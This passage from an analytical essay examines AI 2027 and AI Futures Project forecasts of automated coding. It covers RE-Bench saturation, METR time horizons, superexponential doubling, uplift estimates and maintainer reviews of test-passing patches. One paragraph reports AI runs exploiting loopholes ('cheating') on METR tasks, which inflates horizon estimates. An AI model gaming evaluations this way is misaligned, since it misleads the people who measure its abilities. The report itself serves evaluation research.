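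The forecasters agreed that they should have explained the adjustment more clearly, but defended making it. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that nobody can predict AI with the certainty of physics, and that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. In it, Lifland says he looks at explicit models first and then adjusts their results by judgement.

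Lifland and Jurkovic had a good reason not to use the curve's range directly. Its width reflects only uncertainty about the ceiling, and they warn that it isn't meant to show how sure they were. It assumes that a logistic curve is the right shape and that past scores give the right pace. With a k of 1, a wait until January 2031 would require a ceiling of about 1.506, which would be an implausible coincidence. A ceiling of 2.0 with progress at a third of the pace gives about the same date, so Lifland's late dates make sense mainly as doubts about the pace.

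Jurkovic's range is harder to defend. The write-up says the curve is probably slightly too fast, because the first three months of 2025 had passed without a new record. Yet his range starts and ends earlier than the curve's. He may have had a reason, but the write-up doesn't give one.

Entering the dates by hand also removed the cases in which saturation never happens. Both ranges are lognormal, so every simulated future has a saturation date. The simulation leaves out the roughly 2% of curves that never reach 1.5, and it would also leave out the 25% implied by a mean of 1.67. Changing the ceiling from 2.0 to 1.67, or even to 1.4, would not have changed the published date unless the forecasters had also changed their ranges.

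titotal also questioned the point of the RE-Bench step, since the simulation goes on to extrapolate time horizons and could have started from the horizons already measured. The forecasters accepted that it might have been better to leave RE-Bench out. The step was partly a remnant of a version they had built before METR published its time-horizon paper.

### Forecasts for 2025 and what happened

Several groups made numerical forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI compared the 421 responses to AI Digest's survey with the results, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with them. Sixteen people gave an estimate in Metaculus' *Best normalized RE-Bench score at end of 2025* (2024).

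| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, end of 2025, survey median | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025, Metaculus | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025, AI 2027 | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025, survey median | 88% | 80.9% |

The RE-Bench score of 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covers only five of the seven tasks the survey asked about. If these are the five that Lifland and Jurkovic used, the result is a better test of their forecast than of the survey's. Dropping two tasks can noticeably change a system's average, so the near-perfect accuracy of the survey's median may be partly luck. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

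RE-Bench was thus well short of saturation at the end of 2025. Jurkovic's range had implied roughly a 50% chance of saturation by then, and Lifland's had implied 20–25%. Traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best normalized score achieved* were also too optimistic, giving a 59% chance to a score of 1.2 or more. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, RE-Bench was the question on which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen did worst compared with other respondents, because they expected faster progress. Some respondents predicted scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82. Epoch AI suspects from their written reasons that they had not considered the maximum.

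The logistic curve predicted the score of 1.13 rather well. Starting from 0.6 with a k of 1, it gives 1.08 after a year if the ceiling is 2.0. But it gives 1.12 with a ceiling of 2.25 and 0.98 with a ceiling of 1.55, so the result hardly helps to choose between them. With a slightly different k for each ceiling, all of these curves can pass through both 0.6 and 1.13. They then reach 1.5 at quite different times: about 9 months after the end of 2025 for a ceiling of 2.0, 13 months for 1.67 and 20 months for 1.55. A curve with titotal's ceiling of 1.4 fits the two scores equally well but never reaches 1.5.

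Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's summary, they wrote that the tasks suited the new reasoning models, that AI companies were working hard to raise this score in particular, and that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores are on the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI finds all three reasonable and is puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%.

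The starting point may be part of the answer. Many forecasters started from the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for o3 in December 2024. AI Digest did not count that score, because it came from the best of five attempts and the benchmark allows only one. Under its rules, the record at the time was 62% and had reached only 70% by May 2025. AI 2027 also started from 72%, presumably the same result. Its forecast of 85% by mid-2025 required a gain of 13 points, but the best score was 2.5 points above the starting figure.

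The assumed ceiling is a second likely cause. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had capped scores at about 80%, because earlier analyses had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty and models had collectively solved 87% of them. OpenAI's later audit implies an honest ceiling of no more than 83.6%.

The assumed ceiling strongly affects the forecast when a score is already high. With k at 1 in the formula, going from 72% to 80.9% takes half a year if the ceiling is 100% and about 1.6 years if it is 83.6%. Going from 72% to the survey's 88% takes about a year with a ceiling of 100% and 2.4 years with a ceiling of 90%. With a ceiling of 83.6%, the score never reaches 88%.

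Models can still score above 83.6% by passing faulty problems, and if OpenAI's figures are right, the 87% that Epoch AI counted must include at least 17 faulty problems. Even so, a forecaster who assumed nearly all the problems were sound would have expected much faster progress than an honest solver could make. On RE-Bench, where the best score was less than a third of the way to a ceiling of 2.0, a similar mistake would have changed a one-year forecast by only about a tenth of a point.

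## Time horizons and whether they have an upper limit

The AI Futures Model has no RE-Bench step. Its December 2025 version dated the automated coder by extending METR's time horizons instead.

An ordinary benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. A test that suited GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, is far too easy for a model that writes whole programs. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that we can't forecast the benchmark scores of AI systems in 2035, because nobody has built tests hard enough to challenge them. Time horizons put very different tests on one scale, so a forecaster can extend the trend without choosing a level where it flattens.

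The forecaster still has to choose a required time horizon and decide whether horizons can become infinite, because a trend that reaches infinity on some date passes every finite requirement before then.

### How long a horizon full automation needs

For the April 2025 forecast, Jurkovic put the required 80% horizon at 1.5 months of work and Lifland put it at ten years, which is 80 times as long. Both started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If every doubling takes the same time, the wait is

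months = 4.5 × log₂(required horizon ÷ 15 minutes).

In a working year of 2,000 hours, 1.5 months is 250 hours, which is 1,000 times as long as 15 minutes. Growing by that factor takes about ten doublings, or 45 months at 4.5 months per doubling.

The forecasters also gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. They described their version in words, as 10% less time for each doubling, and titotal turned it into an equation. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05 and the one after that about 3.6, so n doublings take

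months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so the total approaches 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite at month 45. The table also includes an extreme requirement of 1,200 work-years, the amount 100 engineers would do in 12 years.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
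|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 work-years | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 work-years | 23 | 104 | 41 |
| Infinite | Infinitely many | Never | 45 |

If doubling times stay constant, moving from Jurkovic's requirement to Lifland's adds 28 months to the forecast. If they shrink, the same move adds 8 months, and raising the requirement to 1,200 work-years adds only 4 more. If the 10% figure is right, the forecast therefore depends little on what horizon full automation requires.

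The date then depends mostly on the first doubling time and the rate of shrinkage. If each doubling takes 5% less time instead of 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months instead of 45. The forecasters' 80% interval for the first doubling time is 2.5 to 9 months, so with 10% shrinkage the horizon becomes infinite after 25 to 90 months. Yet the original simulation used exactly 10% in every superexponential run. titotal thought, with good reason, that it was crazy to give no uncertainty to one of the most influential numbers in the model.

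The starting horizon also barely affects the date of the infinite horizon. titotal describes a Reddit user who reran the simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes and still got a forecast that peaked in mid-2026, with a median of 2035. Starting that low adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant pace. When each doubling takes less time than the one before, they delay a ten-year horizon by only 8 months.

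*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that lowering the starting horizon also requires changing the doubling time, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on the horizon an AI has already reached. On that view, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling, and the doubling time would fall to 4.5 months by the time the horizon reached 15 minutes.

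This answers the nanosecond example well. But the required horizon matters as little as before, because a forecast that starts from a 15-minute horizon and a 4.5-month doubling time still reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months.

### Whether a horizon can be infinite

Some of the disagreement about infinite horizons comes from people using "horizon" differently. The forecasters measure a task's length by how long successful human baseliners take to do it. An AI then has an infinite horizon if it can achieve the stated success rate on every task people can do, however long it takes them. Other people treat length as a stand-in for a task's intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps it involves. By this definition, every AI has a finite horizon, because some task will always be too hard for it.

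A proof too difficult for any group of people ever to find has no human completion time, so an AI that fails to find it doesn't have a shorter horizon in the human-relative sense. But in the intrinsic sense, the proof is beyond the AI's horizon.

METR's original time-horizon paper bases horizons on how long tasks take humans. It argues that an AI able to complete every task that expert humans can, with a success rate of at least 80%, would by definition have an infinite 80% horizon. If anyone builds such a system, horizons must at some point have grown faster than exponentially, because exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time.

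The forecasters roughly agree. They expect AI to eventually become far better than people at almost every coding task of any length, which they say follows if humans aren't near the limit of coding ability. Their case for infinite horizons therefore depends on that assumption. If the best engineers were already close to the limit, an AI could match them but would have little room to surpass them.

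An AI can be better than people at every task length and still have a finite time horizon, because a horizon depends on the AI's absolute success rate. Suppose a long project consists of month-long parts, and one failed part ruins it. An engineer who gets each part right 95% of the time completes a four-month project 81% of the time and a five-month project 77% of the time. An AI that gets each part right 99% of the time beats the engineer at every length, but its 80% horizon is only 22 months, because its success rate falls below 80% on longer projects.

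Human success also falls with length, as it did for METR's baseliners.

The forecasters allow for this possibility but think it probably won't keep horizons finite. Their definition gives an AI more working time and computing power on longer tasks, so its success rate could rise with task length. The rate could also fall but level off above 80%. In either case, the 80% horizon would be infinite. They consider a drop below 80% on extremely long tasks substantially less likely than these outcomes, though not negligible.

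Lifland supports this with a thought experiment in which a company's own coders work 100 times as fast. They could make 100 attempts in the time a normal coder has for one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 87% when p is only 2%. This chance stays above 80% as long as p is above about 1.6%.

The calculation counters the example of the ruined project only if the attempts are independent and the coders can tell when one has worked. Both conditions are plausible for a program with good tests. They are less plausible for a design whose faults take three years to appear, because someone who misjudges the design once may well repeat the mistake over a hundred attempts.

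Even if horizons eventually become infinite, they could grow exponentially until shortly before then. The forecasters accept that this is conceivable but expect the speedup to show earlier. titotal replies to superexponential arguments in general that infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential, so the forecasters have to defend the one they chose. The infinite-horizon argument is not a reason to assume that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last rather than 2% less, or that this shrinkage starts in 2025.

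The forecasters' second argument is that the skills needed for longer tasks carry over from one long task to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and correction of mistakes. An AI that improves at planning and correcting mistakes should therefore improve at many long tasks at once.

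titotal doubts that longer tasks get easier in this way. An amateur can do a one-week job by following tutorials and copying code, while a one-year job takes somebody with years of experience. Language models may be at a greater disadvantage on long jobs, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects.

Lifland tried to put numbers on his intuition without first checking what they implied. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied that each doubling of the time horizon is about 7% easier than the last. Comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years implied 30%. The AI Futures Model uses a median of 8% throughout, because 30% fits the past badly. It applies the 8% to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better software, rather than to months.

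These guesses place most of the speedup at task lengths that nobody has measured. In the METR data that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed, the difficulty of a task for AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but beyond that it rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling. The data show no sign that later doublings are easier. That counts against a steady 10% from the start, but we can't infer from it what happens with tasks that take several months.

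### Where METR's measurements run out

To estimate a 50% horizon, METR fits a curve to an AI's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works well when the tests include many tasks that the AI can do and many that it can't. Once an AI solves most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a length beyond any task in the tests, so METR has to extrapolate.

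Suppose an AI solves 80% of four-hour tasks and 60% of 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those rates crosses 50% at about 28 hours. If the AI solves 70% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the crossing moves to about 141 hours. With ten 16-hour tasks, one more success would therefore make the estimated horizon about five times as long.

The real estimates are almost as imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR stressed that these measurements are extremely noisy. If time horizons double every four months, growing from the low end of that interval to the high end would take about 15 months. METR later said that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

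Horizon estimates also depend on how METR treats cheating. It can count a run in which the AI exploits a loophole as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Depending on this choice, the horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of at least 24, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. The highest exceeds the 250 hours Jurkovic required for a superhuman coder, although his threshold was for 80% success.

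METR has since extended its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. This weakens the case for an imminent plateau. But the lengths of the added tasks are estimates of how long people would take, so errors in those estimates now affect the horizons too.

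The models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company's programmers have to make judgements as well as write code that passes automatic checks, so a long horizon on checkable tasks could overstate how close an AI is to replacing them.

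Figures from inside OpenAI suggest the same. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. A forecaster can allow for such a gap by requiring a longer horizon on METR's tasks, as Lifland did when he chose ten years. But the size of the allowance is a guess, and if growth is strongly superexponential, even a very large allowance barely changes the forecast date.

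### How the forecasts moved away from horizons

With Lifland's settings, the 2025 horizon forecast's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after errors were fixed and other improvements made, many of which titotal and another critic had suggested. One error, in how the code calculated AI's effect on research speed, accounted for about nine months of the change.

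The AI Futures Model's forecast remained sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon trend. In February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* pointed out that changing one parameter, the rate at which doublings get easier or harder, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note and co-wrote METR's time-horizon paper, suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine this parameter.

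Kwa's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It estimates the share of AI research and development that AI systems can automate, and its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. The share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, so it approaches full automation but never reaches it.

The AI Futures Model also uses a logistic curve for the share of coding that AI can automate. The forecasters had avoided choosing a top score for RE-Bench, but this curve required them to choose a ceiling. They set it at 105% by default because, they reason, a ceiling of exactly 100% would leave some important coding tasks that people always do better. Kwa finds 105% somewhat arbitrary. The choice also affects the result, since getting from the curve's midpoint to full automation takes about 1.5 times as much progress with a ceiling of 101% as with one of 105%.

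In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, that brings the forecast forward by only about six months. He had also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which would bring it forward another 15 months if ten doublings remained. AI Futures Project gives several reasons for the shorter estimate, including the strong results of new models and METR's revised measurements. METR (2026) had re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with new tasks and software, and most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error. Modest changes to the data can therefore move a forecast by many months if they change the estimated doubling time.

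In August 2026, AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive. The one its forecasters prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

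The required level matters much less here than it does when horizon doublings are constant. In the median case, the full model implies an uplift of 32 at the automated coder, and using 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months.

The current uplift is much harder to agree on. Anthropic's employees put theirs at about 4 on average in an April survey, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, the wait is 13 months if the current uplift is 4 and 44 months if it is 1.04. So the largest uncertainty is now the size of the current uplift, which researchers can reduce with better experiments.

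The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The forecasters relate revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and find that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. They then guess what the company's revenue would be when it first gets an automated coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, so their guess is very uncertain.

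The methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement deserves only modest weight because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods. They acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced their choices, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift parameters.

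The table gives the medians for an automated coder.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Little changed | Little changed |
| November 2026, implied | 2027 or earlier | 2027 or earlier |

The December forecasts had wide ranges. AI Futures Project reported at the time that Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of it arriving after 2085. Since August, the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they don't account for governments or companies slowing it down.

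The November dates in the table are inferences from forecasts for a different milestone. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the forecasters as expecting an AI that can do all AI research, including coding, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. An automated coder can't arrive later than that. Lifland's previous median for the research milestone was around 2030.

The main reason for the change was a METR investigation inside Anthropic, not a new time horizon. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

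This is more direct evidence about AI research than a score on separate tasks, but the range is wide. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow progress, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most for projecting the acceleration into 2027. thezvi found the evidence unsurprising and still puts the chance of the research milestone arriving that year at a little under 50%.

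## From a saturated benchmark to real engineering work

An AI that averages 1.5 on RE-Bench would still be far from replacing engineers. The tasks take people up to eight hours, a solution at that level changes only about 250 lines of code, and anyone working on a task can check the score at any time. Lifland and Jurkovic expected such an AI to finish some hours-long jobs with almost no help but to need a lot of supervision on real eight-hour jobs.

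The "benchmarks and gaps" method for forecasting when AI will become a superhuman coder starts with an estimate of when AI will saturate RE-Bench. It then lists what work at a leading AI company demands beyond the benchmark and estimates how many months of progress each demand would take at the 2024 pace. Finally, it adds up the months, shortens the total because AI will be speeding up AI research by then, and subtracts about a month because companies have better models than they have released.

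### The seven gaps

Each gap ends in a milestone that includes all the earlier ones. To cross the feedback gap, for example, an AI has to work without tests on month-long projects in large codebases. The forecasters can therefore add the gaps without counting the same progress twice, provided each estimate covers only the progress still needed after the previous milestone.

The table gives the medians in months at the 2024 pace, with 80% ranges in brackets. The FutureSearch column combines the estimates of two professional forecasters.

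| Gap | What the AI must now be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete month-long projects of up to 10,000 changed lines, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Large codebases | Change over 20,000 lines in files totalling over 500,000 | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Missing feedback | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
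| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Run as 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Unknown others | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
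| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The time-horizon gap has the most data behind it. By Lifland's ranges, the 80% horizon is about 2.7 hours when AI saturates RE-Bench and must reach about 90 hours for the first milestone. That increase takes five doublings, or 15 months at three months each, close to the 18 months his simulation gives.

Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that working in a large codebase is like making the task four times as long. AIs would need two doublings in the length of task they can complete, which would take six months. They halved this to three months because the size of codebase AIs can handle should grow faster when nothing else about the task is getting harder. The FutureSearch forecasters thought an AI might have to understand a million lines of code to make the necessary changes, and that companies might struggle to generate enough training data.

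The largest disagreement is over missing feedback. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so 3.4 times, so the agents may depend much more on feedback. Jurkovic measured how far AI lagged on METR's "messier" tasks, which are less like tidy tests. On tasks of under an hour, the best result on messy tasks matched what AI had achieved on cleaner ones 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the lag was 7 months. He then lowered his estimate because an AI that can manage very long projects should already have learned to cope with some poor feedback.

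Lifland based his estimate on three guesses: removing repeated scored attempts would add 1 to 18 months, doing so would go only 5–50% of the way to work that is very hard to check, and earlier milestones would already have closed 50–90% of the distance. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine these and got 0.8 to 45 months. If the guesses are independent 80% ranges with lognormal distributions, the result is closer to 0.7 to 27 months, with a median of about 4. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses.

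The forecasters expected the gaps in parallel projects and specialisation to take little time to cross, since an AI that had crossed the earlier gaps would have most of the skills and companies can quickly train a model on their own work. There is better data on cost and speed. If the price of a given ability falls tenfold a year, a 30-fold drop takes about 18 months. It takes about 10 months if the price falls 50-fold a year, the median rate Epoch AI found across a range of benchmarks.

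### Adding the gaps

The sums in the table are not the forecasters' median totals. Suppose each of two gaps takes 2, 6 or 18 months, with equal chances. Each median is 6, so the medians add up to 12. But if the gaps are independent, only four of the nine equally likely combinations total 12 months or less, and the other five total at least 20, so the median total is 20 months. It is higher than 12 because an 18-month gap adds 12 months relative to the median, while a 2-month gap saves only 4.

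The effect is weaker if the gaps tend to be long or short together. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a correlation of 0.7 because if one of these abilities is hard for an AI to learn, the others probably will be too. With that correlation and every range treated as lognormal, Lifland's 42 months become a median total of roughly 50.

The total then has to be converted to calendar time. Lifland's medians imply that algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more computing power) will be about 1.17 times as fast as in 2024 when AI saturates RE-Bench, and 8.5 times as fast when a superhuman coder arrives. He treats algorithms as half of all progress and holds the other half at its 2024 pace. If x is the share of the total gap already crossed, the algorithmic pace is

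V(x) = 1.17 × (8.5 ÷ 1.17)^x,

and overall progress is (1 + V(x)) ÷ 2 times as fast as in 2024. Averaged over the whole gap, each month of 2024 progress takes about 0.51 calendar months. Lifland's 42 months therefore shrink to about 22. Jurkovic expected a smaller final speedup, 5.5 times, so his 33 months shrink to about 19.

### Which uncertainty matters most

The forecasters claim that a change of 0.25 in the RE-Bench ceiling moves saturation by about half a year. The next table compares this claim with the rest of the forecast. It applies the factor of 0.51 to Lifland's gaps and uses a logistic curve with a steepness of 1 a year for the ceiling.

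| Change | Approximate delay to the superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1.75 instead of 2.0 | 6 months |
| Ceiling at the bottom of its 80% range, about 1.68 | 9 months |
| Large-codebase gap at the top of its range | 8 months |
| Unknown others at the top of their range | 12 months |
| Missing-feedback gap at the top of its range | 20 months |
| Cost-and-speed gap at the top of its range | 21 months |
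| Time-horizon gap at the top of its range | 64 months |

The time-horizon gap matters most by far, and several other gaps matter more than the ceiling. The exception is a ceiling of 1.5 or lower, because AI would then never saturate RE-Bench. The longest delays are probably underestimates, because the simulation also slows the growth of computing power from 2029.

The assumed speedup of research matters about as much as the gaps. When titotal ran Lifland's original simulation without it, the median date for a superhuman coder was four years later.

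The published forecasts show the same thing.

| Forecast for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| 80% range | December 2025 to after 2050 | 2025 to 2044 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 revision | March 2030 | Not revised | Not revised |
| Overall view, April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

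FutureSearch used the same saturation dates as Lifland, yet its median is at least three years later. They must therefore disagree about what happens after saturation, and the ceiling can't explain any of the gap between their medians.

Lifland's revision added 15 months to his median and left a range of February 2026 to 2095. The largest change came from better accounting for diminishing returns in software research. New assumptions about growth in the number of researchers added about four months, and those about computing power added two. Two other changes affected how the simulation calculates the time-horizon gap, but each moved the median by about a month. None of the changes he lists altered the ceiling or the other six gaps.

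His overall forecast of 2030 was already later than his original simulation's date of December 2028, because he allowed for mistakes in the model and for factors it left out. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he judges that 2030 now seems more accurate.

### Guesses added to guesses

titotal's main objection to the gaps is that they are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so there is no good way to check them. Lifland and Jurkovic had defined each milestone so that a benchmark could eventually test it, but they acknowledged that nobody had built those benchmarks. Splitting the problem into seven parts at least shows where forecasters disagree. It doesn't make the total more reliable if every part is a guess, and the decimal places in the table suggest more precision than there is.

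Some of the guesses also conflict with each other. The large-codebase estimate is based on a three-month doubling time, which the simulation uses at saturation, when the horizon is only a few hours. titotal calculates that, in the runs where doublings speed up, the doubling time would have fallen to about 1.2 months by the time an AI can do month-long projects. On that basis, the gap should be shorter.

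The RE-Bench stage fits poorly with the time-horizon stage for a similar reason. The forecasters guess when the benchmark will be saturated, then guess the time horizon and doubling time on that date, although METR's data already give both for early 2025. titotal wrote that with Lifland's numbers, the result is like AI progress freezing for two years and then resuming.

The medians imply a milder problem. Lifland's saturation date falls in late 2026, about 20 months after the forecast's starting point of a 15-minute horizon. To reach 2.7 hours by then, the horizon must double about every six months. The pace then jumps to one doubling every three months, even in runs that are supposed to have a constant doubling time. Jurkovic's earlier saturation date avoids most of this problem because it implies doubling every three months from the start.

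Lifland conceded that the RE-Bench stage may not have belonged in the model. He also accepted that the number of freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast, and that he had probably tuned some of them to his existing beliefs without meaning to. But the forecasters defended estimating things they had no data on, because they would otherwise have had to leave out factors they considered highly relevant. That is a fair defence of including a feedback gap, since leaving it out amounts to guessing that it is zero. The same argument doesn't justify the extra RE-Bench stage, which replaced measured starting values with guessed ones.

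The AI Futures Model of December 2025 dropped the RE-Bench stage and the list of gaps. It adjusts METR's time-horizon trend for changes in computing power, the number of researchers and AI's help with research. According to AI Futures Project, the median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder moved from 2027–2028 to 2032, mostly because of better modelling of how AI speeds up research.

Dropping the list of gaps made the model simpler, but the gaps still exist. A forecaster who thinks AI will struggle without feedback now has to account for this by raising the required horizon, which hardly delays the forecast date if doublings speed up. In the older model, with Lifland's settings, an extra year for the feedback gap always added about six calendar months.

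### Code that passes tests but isn't good enough

Forecasters can agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise and still disagree by many years about when automation will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Lifland and the start-up Mechanize, who disagree mainly about how closely benchmark progress tracks progress towards human-level AI. Researchers have begun to gather evidence on part of this disagreement by checking whether code that passes automatic tests is good enough to use.

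METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small study with 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the tests the original human author had written, and it passed them 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its patches (proposed code changes) by hand, and none was ready to use.

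Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task had taken a maintainer. So the AI had saved some work, but much less than passing the tests would suggest. The estimate is very rough because it is based on only four patches and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects.

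In the larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four actual maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI patches without being told who or what had written each one. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved scores 50%.

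Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the test scores. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the reported problem.

Test scores can also be too low, because some tests reject correct solutions. METR checked a small, non-random set of failed patches covering 27 problems and found this in only one. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found far more cases, but it had selected problems that a model often failed. Correcting for the rate METR found barely changes the result.

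METR also converted the scores to time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when tests judged its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Test-based horizons passed 8 minutes between June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released with a horizon of 4 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released with a horizon of 31 minutes. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so the maintainer-based horizon lagged the test-based one by 7 to 15 months. Jurkovic found the same range of lags for messy tasks.

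That lag is the closest thing to a measurement of the feedback gap, because the maintainers applied standards that no test had specified. It is longer than Jurkovic's 3 months or Lifland's 6, and shorter than FutureSearch's 18. It makes 3 months look optimistic, but it doesn't refute either of the lower figures, since both forecasters expected AI to learn some of these skills while crossing the earlier gaps. The horizons are uncertain because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length.

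The lag may also depend on what a company trains its models to do. GPT-5 had a horizon of 39 minutes when tests graded its work but only 2 minutes when maintainers did, and the maintainers judged its code quality much worse than that of Anthropic's models. From Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. The gap could therefore close quickly if companies work on it directly, but persist if they train mainly on what tests can check.

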